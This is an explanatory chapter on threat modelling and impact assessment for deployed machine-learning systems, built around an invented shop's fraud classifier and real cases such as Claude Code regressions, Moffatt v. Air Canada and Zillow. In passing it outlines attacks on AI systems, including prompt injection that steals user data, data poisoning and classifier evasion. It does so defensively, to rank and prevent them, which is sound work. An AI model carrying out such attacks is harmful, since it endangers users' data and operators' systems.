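The shop receives 3,300 honest orders a day, and its classifier normally blocks 2 per cent of them, or 66. (All the shop's figures are invented.) Suppose a bad data feed raises this to 6 per cent, or 198. The classifier now blocks 132 more honest orders a day, at €10 each. If nobody notices for ten days, the 1,320 extra blocked orders cost the shop €13,200, not counting any cost of working without the model.

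If the shop noticed and repaired the fault after one day, the fault would cost €1,320. An alarm that prevented the other nine days of the fault would save €11,880 each time such a fault occurred, which gives the shop an idea of how much to spend on monitoring.

A gradual decline can do more damage because it is easier to miss. Suppose drift raises the share of wrongly blocked orders by 0.1 percentage points a day. The shop then blocks about three more customers each day than the day before, which nobody would notice, but after 40 days the share has also reached 6 per cent. By then the shop has blocked about 2,700 extra customers. This costs roughly €27,000, twice as much as the sudden fault did in ten days.

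### Noticing a fault that raises no alarm

The bad feed illustrates the NCSC's warning that a model cannot detect its own spike in errors. The classifier calculates a score only from the values it receives about the customer. If a ten-year-old account arrives as zero days old, a large order from it looks like typical fraud, and the classifier may even become more confident.

The true outcomes arrive too late to help. Cardholders take weeks to dispute a missed fraud, and nobody can dispute a wrongly blocked order because no payment takes place. The shop learns of that mistake only if the customer complains or an employee checks the order.

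But it can count blocked orders immediately. On an ordinary day the classifier blocks about 96 orders, 66 honest and 30 fraudulent. With the bad feed it blocks 228, so anyone watching the count would notice the change on the first day.

The shop cannot tell from the count alone whether the classifier is failing or correctly catching a wave of fraud. An employee could find out by checking 20 of the blocked orders. About 17 would be honest if the feed were bad, but only about six would be if a wave of fraud had produced the same count. The shop needs both the count and the check, because about 14 of the 20 would be honest on an ordinary day, and a rise from 14 to 17 could easily be chance.

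A lower count can be a bad sign. In the earlier example, the share of orders the classifier blocked fell from 2.9 to 2.2 per cent when thieves found its weak spot, because it was letting nearly all of their orders through.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing a model periodically as well as monitoring its inputs and outputs. The shop could keep a set of old orders whose correct labels it knows and run them through the classifier every night. This would probably reveal a supplier's update, because some of the same orders would get different labels. It would miss the broken feed, since the stored orders contain the correct account ages, and it would miss drift, since they date from before customers changed. The shop also has to protect the stored orders, because an attacker who altered them would make the comparison worthless.

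A check on the incoming values works better for the broken feed. A sudden rise in accounts that are zero days old should raise an alarm before the classifier has scored many orders.

### A supplier's changes

A business that rents a model has less to inspect and may not know that anything has changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming assistant, Claude Code, worse in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a fault that made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The assistant became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction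 to keep answers short, which it removed four days later.

The early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Several weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction to be brief. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3 per cent drop.

According to Fortune (2026), several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". These reactions are hard to reconcile with a 3 per cent drop, but the test measured only one of the three changes. Heavy users probably also had more of the long, interrupted sessions in which the assistant lost its earlier reasoning.

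All three changes affected only the software around Anthropic's models, so businesses that called the models directly were not affected. But that software included a kit for building agents, which the invented shop might well have used for its customer-service assistant. If the shop tested the assistant on 100 stored conversations, a decline of this size might produce only three more failures, which could easily be due to chance. To detect the decline, the shop would need to test more conversations or count complaints carefully. Anthropic says users' reports led it to the faults.

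Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests on 29 August, and in the worst hour on 31 August the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. One day at that rate would do as much damage as 20 days at the original rate. A team that uses the formula should therefore not assume that a minor fault will stay minor while the team waits.

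The average also hid large differences between users. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, and about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misdirected message. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules, which protected customers, also delayed the repair by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

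### Working without the model

Once the shop notices a fault, it has to decide what to do until the repair is ready. Since its 2025 outage, Cloudflare has gone back to the last configuration known to work whenever it can, which it calls "fail stale". Otherwise it chooses between "fail open", which keeps the service running with reduced functions, and "fail closed", which stops it. If its classifier were off, the shop would accept every order if it failed open and refuse every order if it failed closed.

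| | Cost of missed fraud per day | Cost of blocked customers per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | €333 | €660 | €993 |
| Faulty classifier left on | €333 | €1,980 | €2,313 |
| Every order accepted | €3,333 | €0 | €3,333 |
| Every order refused | €0 | €33,000 | €33,000 |

If the bad feed does not affect how much fraud the classifier catches, the shop loses less by leaving the faulty classifier on than by switching it off, as long as it wrongly blocks less than about 9 per cent of honest orders. This threshold again depends on the €10. Accepting every order would also become more expensive once thieves heard about it. A bank whose face check failed would probably stop opening accounts instead, because most applicants can wait a day and a fraudulent account can do lasting damage.

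An older model is a good fallback after a bad update, but it would not help with the broken feed because it would receive the same wrong account ages. Cloudflare had a similar problem when it moved two services to older software that had a milder form of the same fault. After drift, an older model may be even further out of date. After poisoning, the shop would need a version from before the attack. OWASP's *General controls* recommends tracking versions of the code, settings, training data and model together, so a team can return to a combination that worked. A shop that rents its model can do this only if the supplier keeps old versions available.

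Simple rules are less accurate than a model but more predictable. The NCSC suggests if-then rules outside the model as one of several layers of protection, and some of them could keep running when the model cannot. For example, the shop could hold any order above €300 that is going to a new address. Thieves would soon learn to keep their orders below €300, so the rule is suitable for a few days at most.

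The remaining option is for people to check the orders themselves. If each check takes five minutes, checking all 3,333 of the day's orders would take 278 hours, or about 35 employees working eight-hour shifts. Checking only the 228 that the faulty classifier blocks would take 19 hours, which two or three people could manage.

The shop may not even have these people. It probably moved its order checkers to other jobs when it introduced the classifier, and it may since have grown too large for them to handle. Newer employees may have seen only flagged orders, and so have little sense of what an ordinary order looks like. Checking a random sample of orders every week would keep some employees in practice.

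The customer-service assistant can fall back on a second supplier, but both may fail together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping failures on 3 September 2026. OpenAI fixed its first problem in about half an hour, while some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours. The companies gave separate explanations, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. However, Grok's owner apologised to other companies that use its computing centre, so suppliers that look independent may share equipment.

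Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that outages are common but rarely affect all three services at once. A second supplier would therefore help during most outages. For the rest, the shop needs something that works without a language model, such as a contact form that employees answer later.

### How far Zillow's model was to blame

The American property company Zillow lost far more money when its forecasts of house prices failed. It bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them, using a pricing algorithm and specialist analysts to decide what to offer. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote off about $304 million on houses it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for, and predicted further losses of $240 million to $265 million. Its chief executive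 blamed the unpredictability of house prices.

The algorithm was not the only problem. Investors alleged that managers raised its offers by as much as 7 per cent to catch up with competitors, according to court orders that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also allegedly gave its contractors less work at lower rates, and many turned down new jobs. Houses that Zillow could not renovate or sell piled up, and it had to pay the costs of owning them.

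Figures in the orders allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from managers' additions to offers. Zillow overpaid for nearly 18,000 houses and expected to lose up to $569 million, or about $32,000 a house. It planned to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. If managers had added the maximum of 7 per cent to every offer, or about $28,000 at that price, their additions would account for most of the loss. They presumably added less to many offers, so a substantial part of the loss probably came from bad forecasts and delays. Zillow told investors that the algorithm's error rate had been far more volatile than it expected.

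Like the shop, Zillow learned outcomes late. It could be sure it had overpaid for a house only when it came to sell it, and by then it had bought many more.

Bishop (2026), in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*, reports that in October 2026 the company agreed to settle the claim that it had misled investors about the business. If the court approves the settlement, no trial will determine how much of the loss came from the algorithm and how much from the people who overrode it.

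## Who is harmed

Zillow's shareholders bore most of the cost of its bad home purchases, but employees also lost their jobs, and homeowners who sold to Zillow at inflated prices gained. The company's expected loss includes neither of these effects because it counts only losses to the operator, the organisation that runs the model and acts on its outputs.

Six groups could be harmed in the example of the invented shop. The operator is the shop itself, its staff include the people who check flagged orders and answer complaints, and its users are the shoppers. The fourth group is people who never visited the site but are still assessed by the fraud classifier, such as the owner of a stolen card. The fifth is honest competitors, which are other shops and the sellers of rival products. The sixth is the public, which is everyone else, including the taxpayers who fund hospitals and the police.

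| Harm bearer | Misclassification | Attacker-desired output | Loss of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Repays the bank after a missed fraud | Honours discount codes it never meant to issue | Loses sales every day until someone notices |
| Staff | Take the blame for a wrong label they approved | Face angry shoppers when the shop cancels shared codes | Check hundreds of extra orders by hand |
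| Users | Cannot buy what they came for | Buy a worse coat because of false ratings | Many meet the same refusal in one week |
| People judged without being users | Have to dispute a charge on a stolen card | Find an account in their name that an impostor opened | Never receive a present because their address looked suspicious |
| Honest competitors | Compete with thieves who resell stolen goods cheaply | Lose sales to the falsely rated coat | Disappear from recommendations when the engine fails |
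| The public | Suffers other crimes that the fraud pays for | Can rely less on honest reviews | Pays for hospital care when patients cannot get medicine |

The operator occupies three of the eighteen cells. They are the easiest to fill in, because the shop's own accounts contain the figures.

### Kinds of harm

The table shows who is harmed but gives little detail on the kind of harm. In 2022 the NCSC divided harm into virtual, physical and reputational, which helps with this, although it did not define the terms. Virtual harm presumably means damage to data, accounts and other things that exist on computers.

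Suppose the shop also sells medicine, and its classifier wrongly labels a patient's order as fraud. The patient suffers virtual harm if the shop closes their account, physical harm if they miss several doses, and reputational harm if the shop names them to other shops as a suspected fraudster. A team that thinks only of its own reputation could easily miss the last one. The division has no obvious place for lost money or time, the most common harms in the shop's case.

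MITRE's list of external harms includes financial harm, but its categories overlap. "Financial" and "reputational" are kinds of harm, while "user" and "societal" describe who is harmed. MITRE defines user harm as financial, reputational or other harm to individual victims rather than to the organisation, so a theft of €100 from a shopper fits under both "financial" and "user".

In MITRE's list, societal harm can affect the general public or a vulnerable group, such as children who see vulgar content. Reputational harm covers only organisations, and no entry deals specifically with staff, competitors or physical injury. A team can avoid these gaps by listing the six harm bearers as rows of a table and asking about money, time, health, data and reputation for each.

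### Losses that fall on others

An operator has practical reasons to rank threats by its own losses. It knows its own costs better than anyone else's, and it pays for the controls. The argument against such a ranking has three premises:

1. The operator ranks each threat by the loss it expects to bear itself.
2. Some threats also cause losses that other people bear.
3. The ratio between the operator's loss and other people's losses differs from one threat to another.

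It follows that the ranking understates some threats relative to others.

People often leave out the third premise, but the conclusion depends on it. If others lost €1 for every €1 the operator lost, the operator's totals would be half the true size, but its ranking would still be correct.

The shop's figures support the third premise. The broken data feed wrongly blocked 1,320 extra customers in ten days and cost the shop €13,200. An attacker who obtained 330 undeserved discount codes, at €40 each, would cost it the same amount, so a ranking by the shop's own loss would treat the two threats as equal. The codes would do little harm to anyone else, and the people who used them would gain what the shop lost. The blocked customers, however, lost time, and some of them went without what they needed.

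A company's ranking of threats should cover harm to others as well as its own losses. OWASP tells organisations to look for risks to "the organization or others", and a company cannot tell from a list of its own costs which customers need protection. Counting only the company's losses is reasonable for forecasting costs or buying insurance.

The operator's figures can also overstate the total harm. If a blocked shopper buys the same coat from another shop, that shop gains a sale, so part of the €10 has only moved from one business to another.

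### The same 1,320 customers in one district

If the faulty refusals are spread evenly over the roughly 33,000 honest orders of those ten days, most of the shoppers affected will try again later or go elsewhere. If each of the 1,320 refused shoppers loses 15 minutes, they lose 330 hours in total.

Suppose instead that 1,000 of them live in one district, where customers normally place 2,000 honest orders in that time (these figures are invented too). The fault now blocks half of the district's honest orders, in addition to the usual 2 per cent, but only about 1 per cent of those from everywhere else. The shop still loses €13,200.

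The same number of refusals may harm customers more. Someone whose order fails can often ask a neighbour to place it, but here the neighbour's order may fail too. People who order often will also be refused several times, and a fifth refusal in ten days is probably more than five times as annoying as the first.

Even if the customers lost 330 hours in both cases, many people would think it unfair for one district to suffer three-quarters of the errors. The objection is stronger if the residents are poorer than average or mostly belong to one ethnic group, and discrimination law may then apply.

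Concentration does make the fault easier to find. In a district with 200 honest orders a day, the number wrongly blocked would jump from about four to 104. The shop would see this on the first day if it counted refusals by district.

The shop's loss can also understate the harm to customers who need medicine. Suppose 20 of the 1,320 customers need a medicine that no nearby pharmacy stocks. At €10 each, they account for €200 of the shop's loss, or 1.5 per cent, even if one of them ends up in hospital.

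Even €200 may overstate what these customers cost the shop. A shopper who can buy a coat elsewhere takes the sale to a competitor, but a patient with no alternative keeps trying until an order goes through, so the shop may lose nothing. Because the customers who suffer most can cost the shop least, it should record them separately instead of counting everyone at the same €10.

### How much of the loss returns to the operator

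A defender of the operator's ranking can reply that other people's losses often come back to the operator. Victims claim compensation, regulators impose fines and customers leave. A sensible operator would already include these costs:

operator's full loss = direct loss + (share returned × losses of others)

If the operator bore the whole loss from every threat, the argument would fail because its second premise would be false.

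For example, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept applications after the trip.

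Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of CA$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not refund the difference.

Air Canada told the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

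The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a machine-learning model, but the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on whether it did.

The damages made the operator cover the full amount that one passenger, Moffatt, had overpaid. But Moffatt had kept a screenshot, argued the case without a lawyer and waited 15 months from the first refund request to the decision, and many people would give up on a $650 claim that took this much effort.

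Suppose a hypothetical 100 passengers had received the same answer and lost the same amount, but only one had made a claim. Together they would have lost $65,088, and the airline would have paid about 1.2 per cent of that. The decision is a weak guide to what a court elsewhere would do because, as Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court.

The shop's blocked customers would have more difficulty getting compensation than Moffatt did. The shop made them no false promise, and a business can usually refuse an order unless the reason is discriminatory. Few people would start a legal claim over a lost quarter of an hour. The owner of a stolen card has a better chance of getting the money back, because banks have a routine procedure for disputed charges.

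Concern for its reputation gives an operator a reason to prevent harm when customers know that it treated them badly and can switch to another supplier. A patient with no other supplier cannot switch, and people who were never customers have no purchases to stop. When false ratings lower an honest seller's coat in a product ranking, shoppers do not know that the ranking was manipulated.

Public records of incidents capture large, visible harms better than small, diffuse ones. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT points out that rating incidents individually does not capture diffuse harms that build up over many events. If 1,320 shoppers each reported a refused order, the tracker might list 1,320 negligible incidents.

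Regulation can cover harms that no victim would sue over, but only if a rule applies and the regulator finds out about them. A fine can give the operator a reason to act without compensating the victims.

Fines and compensation make the operator bear some of the harm to others, but the share varies widely between threats. It is highest for large losses that identifiable people can prove, and lowest for small, scattered or unnoticed ones. Adding expected fines and compensation to the operator's loss therefore improves the ranking of threats but leaves it incomplete.

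### Errors that fall mostly on one group

The district example was invented, but some real models make far more mistakes about one group than another. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the face recognition software that police use to search a national database of photographs for suspects, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. In this test, a false positive is a suggested match for a person who is not in the database.

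At one of the lower settings for accepting a match, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, more than 100 times the rate for white people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women.

A false match does not lead directly to an arrest. The Home Office said trained officers check suggested matches, and that it had bought a replacement system without a significant bias. But an innocent person whose photograph comes up may still attract police attention, and that person is not a user of the software.

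The decision about the setting also shows how an operator's interests can differ from those of the people it judges. *The Guardian* reported that police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Missed leads hinder the police, but much of the harm from a false match falls on someone else.

The shop could have a similar problem without any change in its totals. Suppose 5 per cent of the 99,000 honest orders in an ordinary month come from people who have recently moved to the country and have little purchase history, and the classifier blocks 20 per cent of those orders (both percentages are invented).

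That makes 990 blocked orders out of 4,950, or half of the 1,980 blocked that month. The other 990 come from the remaining 94,050 orders, an error rate of about 1 per cent. Newcomers would be about 19 times as likely as other customers to have an honest order refused, but the monthly cost of blocked customers would still be €19,800.

The shop can find this out only by calculating the error rate for each group. This is fairly easy for new accounts or for districts. But the shop probably does not know its customers' ethnic origin or religion, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information.

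*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, makes this kind of check easier. Under the amendment, companies that supply or use any AI system may process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct harmful bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

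For a shop like this one, the amendment grants a permission but explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. An operator that ranks threats by its own loss has little reason to use it, because the €19,800 loss is the same however the errors are distributed.

### Formal impact assessments

The law will soon require some organisations to consider other people's losses. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI systems, which it calls "deployers", to assess the effect on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before they first use the system. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services. It also covers companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

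A deployer has to describe:

- how it will use the system
- for how long and how often it will use it
- which categories of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms those people might suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer must send the results to the national supervisory authority and update the assessment when the facts change. The 2026 amendment lets the deployer reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment it has already done. The EU's AI Office is to provide a questionnaire.

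None of this was mandatory in December 2026, because the amendment had moved the start date for this class of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

Even then, the shop would probably not have to carry out an assessment. It is not a public service, and the Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The shop could still use the list voluntarily. The item on categories of people would prompt it to consider newcomers and patients, whom its monthly accounts leave out.

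The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is broader and voluntary. It gives organisations of any kind, from shops to government departments, guidance on when and how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, and how to document the results. It also covers benefits, which a threat model usually leaves out. The shop's classifier blocks some honest shoppers but also protects cardholders from thieves, so a team that listed only harms might remove a model that does more good than harm.

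Impact assessments and security threat models overlap, but they are used to find different things. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies six ways AI causes harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: failures of the AI, failures of human oversight and harm from the way an organisation integrates the system into its work.

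A security threat model focuses on attacks, and the impact questions extend it to accidental failures. An impact assessment can also cover harm from a model that works exactly as its owner intended. For example, an insurer's model might correctly predict that people with a certain illness will make expensive claims, and the insurer might then charge those people more than they can afford. The model has not misclassified anyone, no attacker has gained anything and the service is reliable, so asking the three impact questions would not reveal this harm.

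Article 27 does not specifically require the assessment to cover who would gain from manipulating the system or how they might do it. A city that used a model to check applications for housing benefit could describe every group of applicants carefully and never consider a landlord who submits false applications until some get through. The city could use a threat model to identify that landlord and the assessment to identify tenants who might lose their benefits if the city responded by making its checks stricter.

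## Turning the answers into priorities

The invented shop has now listed more harms than it can deal with at once, so it has to decide which to address first. Most methods rank threats by combining how bad each would be with how likely it is.

Many teams use a grid. They label the likelihood and impact of each threat low, medium or high, and read the priority from the square where the two labels meet. Suppose the shop calls a monthly probability medium if it is between 10 and 50 per cent, and a loss medium if it is between €10,000 and €100,000. The shop compares three threats whose losses it has already estimated: a month in which thieves evade the fraud classifier, an automated attack on the discount codes, and ten days of the faulty data feed. Both the probabilities and the losses are invented.

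| Threat | Monthly probability | Loss if it happens | Priority in the grid | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 5% | €260,000 | Medium (low × high) | €13,000 |
| Discount abuse | 30% | €40,000 | Medium (medium × medium) | €12,000 |
| Data-feed fault | 20% | €13,200 | Medium (medium × medium) | €2,640 |

The grid gives all three threats the same priority, even though evasion and discount abuse each cost the shop on average more than four times as much as the data-feed fault (probability times loss, in the last column). A grid can also exaggerate small differences. If the data-feed fault cost €9,900, its impact would drop from medium to low.

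Expected loss doesn't show how much the shop could lose in a single month. For evasion it is €13,000 a month, but in any given month the shop would lose either nothing or €260,000. Expected loss also covers only the shop's own money. The data-feed fault wrongly blocks 1,320 shoppers when it happens, or 264 a month on average. Evasion lets through 2,600 extra frauds when it happens, or 130 a month on average, and each may leave a cardholder with a charge to dispute. Discount abuse harms hardly anyone outside the shop. Ranked by people affected, the data-feed fault comes first and discount abuse last, so the shop should record the number of people affected alongside the expected loss.

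### Ratings without a probability

Some methods rate severity but not probability. Marshall and colleagues rated targeted misclassification "critical" and random misclassification "important" by comparing each with its nearest equivalent in ordinary computer security. They rated data poisoning the same way. Poisoning aimed at particular cases is critical, like a hidden program that lets an intruder stay on a machine, and poisoning that makes a model worse overall is important.

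For misclassification and poisoning, the rating depends only on the type of attack. A team can therefore find it in seconds, but a hospital and a music service would get the same rating for a targeted misclassification. An attack that recovers training data is rated important by default, and critical if the data is sensitive or personal. Marshall and colleagues describe no test of whether the ratings predict harm.

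*Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) later revised how Microsoft rates such flaws. The rating depends on what the attacker can do, whom the model affects, and how easy the flaw is to exploit. Prompt injection is rated "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything, and "important" if the user has to click on something. Poisoning is "critical" if the model makes decisions about other users, but "low" if it affects only the attacker.

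This is closer to an impact question, but Microsoft wrote the table to sort reports of flaws in its own products. The shop's discount abuse fits it poorly. The attacker acts on their own behalf and takes nobody's data, so the attack seems to count as manipulated output. Microsoft handles that as a content issue with no severity level, so a threat that costs the shop €12,000 a month on average could go unrated.

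Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, start from the parts of a system instead of a list of attacks. They adapt failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers developed for military equipment and later used in aircraft and cars. For each asset, the team works through four steps:

1. List what the asset is supposed to do and what it must not do.
2. Note what it needs from other assets.
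3. List the ways it could fail, with their causes and their effects on the next part, the whole system and the end user.
4. Link each failure to one or more of the six threats in STRIDE, an older Microsoft method. These are impersonation, tampering, denying one's own actions, disclosure of information, denial of service and gaining unauthorised privileges.

The shop could apply this to the feed that gives the classifier each account's age. If the feed failed and sent zero for every account, the classifier would produce wrong scores, the payment system would block orders, and honest customers would go without their goods. The team can find this fault without imagining an attacker.

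The weak point is the DREAD score that Mauri and Damiani use to rank threats. It averages five marks from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of affected users and ease of discovery. They tried it on a system that predicts equipment failures for a European solar-energy company. The three threats they scored received 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2, all "medium risk". Tampering with the training data had the highest mark for damage but came second overall, because ease of discovery counts as much as damage. A threat with 10 for damage and 1 for everything else would average only 2.8.

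Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD scores are subjective and can be inconsistent, and that specialists no longer recommend relying on them alone. They carried out the solar-energy case themselves and report no test with other users.

### Counting the attacker's difficulties

An attack that would do great damage may be very hard to carry out. Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts in security and machine learning to compare the features of attacks in pairs, for example which of two kinds of access is harder to get. They used a standard technique to turn the answers into weights and detect contradictions, which the experts corrected. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bitton and colleagues consider strong.

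The experts gave the most weight to the access and knowledge an attacker needs, and less to the attack's impact. Poisoning received a fairly low severity score because it requires write access to the training data. An analyst who used this score alone could give a devastating attack low priority.

Bitton and colleagues also calculate the risk of a whole route through a company's network:

risk = impact × chance of success at each step, multiplied together

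A step has a 0.71, 0.61 or 0.35 chance of success, depending on its difficulty. In their demonstration on a simplified network, an attacker can query the model directly and evade it, with an impact of 0.33. The other route goes through the company's web server to the database of training data, which the attacker poisons, with an impact of 0.66:

evasion: 0.61 × 0.33 = 0.20

poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

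Poisoning has twice the impact of evasion but half the risk, so the company should deal with evasion first. The impact figures depend only on the type of damage. Poisoning scores 0.66 because it involves both tampering and denial of service, which count for 0.33 each, even though the experts judged tampering more severe. Bitton and colleagues did not compare the results with attacks on real companies.

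Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automate most of this work. The system's owner chooses an attacker, such as a customer, and fills in a questionnaire about how easily that person could interfere with the model and how serious different results would be. For each attack on a prepared list, the program multiplies the scores for the conditions the attack needs and rescales the result to get its feasibility. It then calculates:

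risk score = feasibility × success rate × impact × 10

The success rate comes from a database of published experiments on similar systems. A language model extracted the data from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. More than half of the papers are about computer vision, so the database may be a poor guide to attacks on a fraud classifier.

The printed formula for impact appears to contain an error that would affect anyone trying to reproduce the scores. It multiplies together one minus the severity of each harm, so the most severe harm possible would give a risk of zero. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with severity, so they presumably meant to subtract this product from one.

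They tested FRAME on six real systems. One of these, a model that decides which product reviews shoppers see first on a trading site, resembles part of the invented shop. For an attacker who poses as a buyer, rewriting reviews until they reached the top scored 5.98 out of 10. The top score for slowing the model down was 2.85, and copying the model scored 2.68. The system's owners agreed with this order and added that somebody would quickly notice a slowdown.

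Across the six systems, a panel of three experts rated FRAME's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the owners and experts saw the ranking before they judged it, and people easily agree with a plausible list. A better test would be to have the experts rank the attacks themselves and then compare their list with FRAME's.

Shapira and colleagues also recalculate the scores after a defence, but seem to make an error. Retraining the review model reduces the success rate of the rewriting attack to 30 per cent, so they multiply the old score of 5.98 by 0.3 and get 1.80, which moves the attack from first place to fourth. But the old score already includes the old success rate. If that rate had been 60 per cent, retraining would have halved the score to 2.99, and the attack would still have come first. An owner who trusted the lower figure might stop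 working on the most serious threat too soon.

Both methods estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, but not how often anyone will try, which NIST treats as a separate part of likelihood. They can help the shop compare attacks on the same model, but not determine whether the monthly probability of evasion is 5 per cent.

### Simulated losses

A team that wants results in money can ask experts for ranges and combine them by computer. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that does this. The user draws the system with ready-made symbols and names the asset that most needs protection. The tool then suggests threats from the catalogues of OWASP, MITRE and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

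The next stage is a business impact analysis, which lists the losses each threat could cause the organisation, such as fines or lost customers. For each loss, an expert estimates the lowest and highest amount, the lowest and highest number of occurrences, and their confidence in both ranges. The tool draws random values from these ranges 100,000 times. It allows for occasional losses far above the expert's upper estimate, because real losses often include a few extreme cases.

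To test the tool, four experts identified 44 threats to a healthcare data platform by hand. Seven people with no stated security knowledge then watched a tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist who knew little about AI, found all the relevant threats. This is encouraging, but participants only had to select from the tool's list of 96 threats, which already contained everything the experts had found. Participants rated the tool's usability at 62 out of 100 on average, with individual scores from 45 to 85.

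The workshop did not test the simulated losses, which von der Assen and colleagues demonstrated at a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. For customers leaving after a data leak, the estimates were up to five incidents in ten years, at CHF 100,000 to CHF 500,000 each. The simulation gave a middle value of CHF 1.8 million and a pessimistic value of CHF 2.7 million, which losses should exceed one time in five. The pessimistic value is hard to reconcile with the estimates, since five incidents at the highest cost come to only CHF 2.5 million. The firm could have caught the discrepancy by multiplying its two highest estimates, and any team that uses a simulation should make the same check.

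The tool labels the middle value "expected", although it is the median, the amount that losses exceed half the time. The difference between the median and the mean matters for rare threats. If each of the shop's threats happens at most once a month, evasion costs €156,000 in an average year and discount abuse €144,000. But there is a 54 per cent chance of no evasion in a given year, so its median cost is zero, while the median for discount abuse is €160,000. A manager who looked only at the median would ignore evasion, even though it costs more on average.

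### What is known about how often attacks happen

No published source gives the monthly probability that thieves will evade an online shop's fraud classifier. The best-known survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), is now four years old. It covered 139 practitioners and found that evasion and poisoning occurred, but that ordinary security problems were more common and caused more concern.

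They recruited people through their own contacts and online communities. Nine of those they approached declined because they knew too little, had no experience of the subject or found it irrelevant. Leaving such people out probably makes attacks look more common, but companies do not notice every attack, so some go uncounted. Respondents also tended to confuse attacks with accidental failures, and only about one in twenty worked in finance or insurance, where companies have the most reason to look for fraud.

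Low concern among practitioners may be justified. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that it reflects how little access companies gave outsiders to their models. That reason is weaker now that any visitor can message a customer-service assistant.

Recent collections of cases mostly cover language models. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) analyses 36 cases of prompt injection between February 2023 and January 2026, 21 of them from 2025 or later. Prompt injection may have become more common, but the total includes researchers' demonstrations, so it partly reflects how many people were looking for such attacks.

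For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 incidents involving AI agents that became public between January 2025 and October 2026. They checked each one against the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76. In one case, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

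Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. The agent was usually doing what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. FRAME, Microsoft's ratings and the scores from Bitton and colleagues all deal with attacks, so none would have ranked these 62 incidents. The shop's list should therefore also include accidents its assistant could cause, such as refunding the wrong order.

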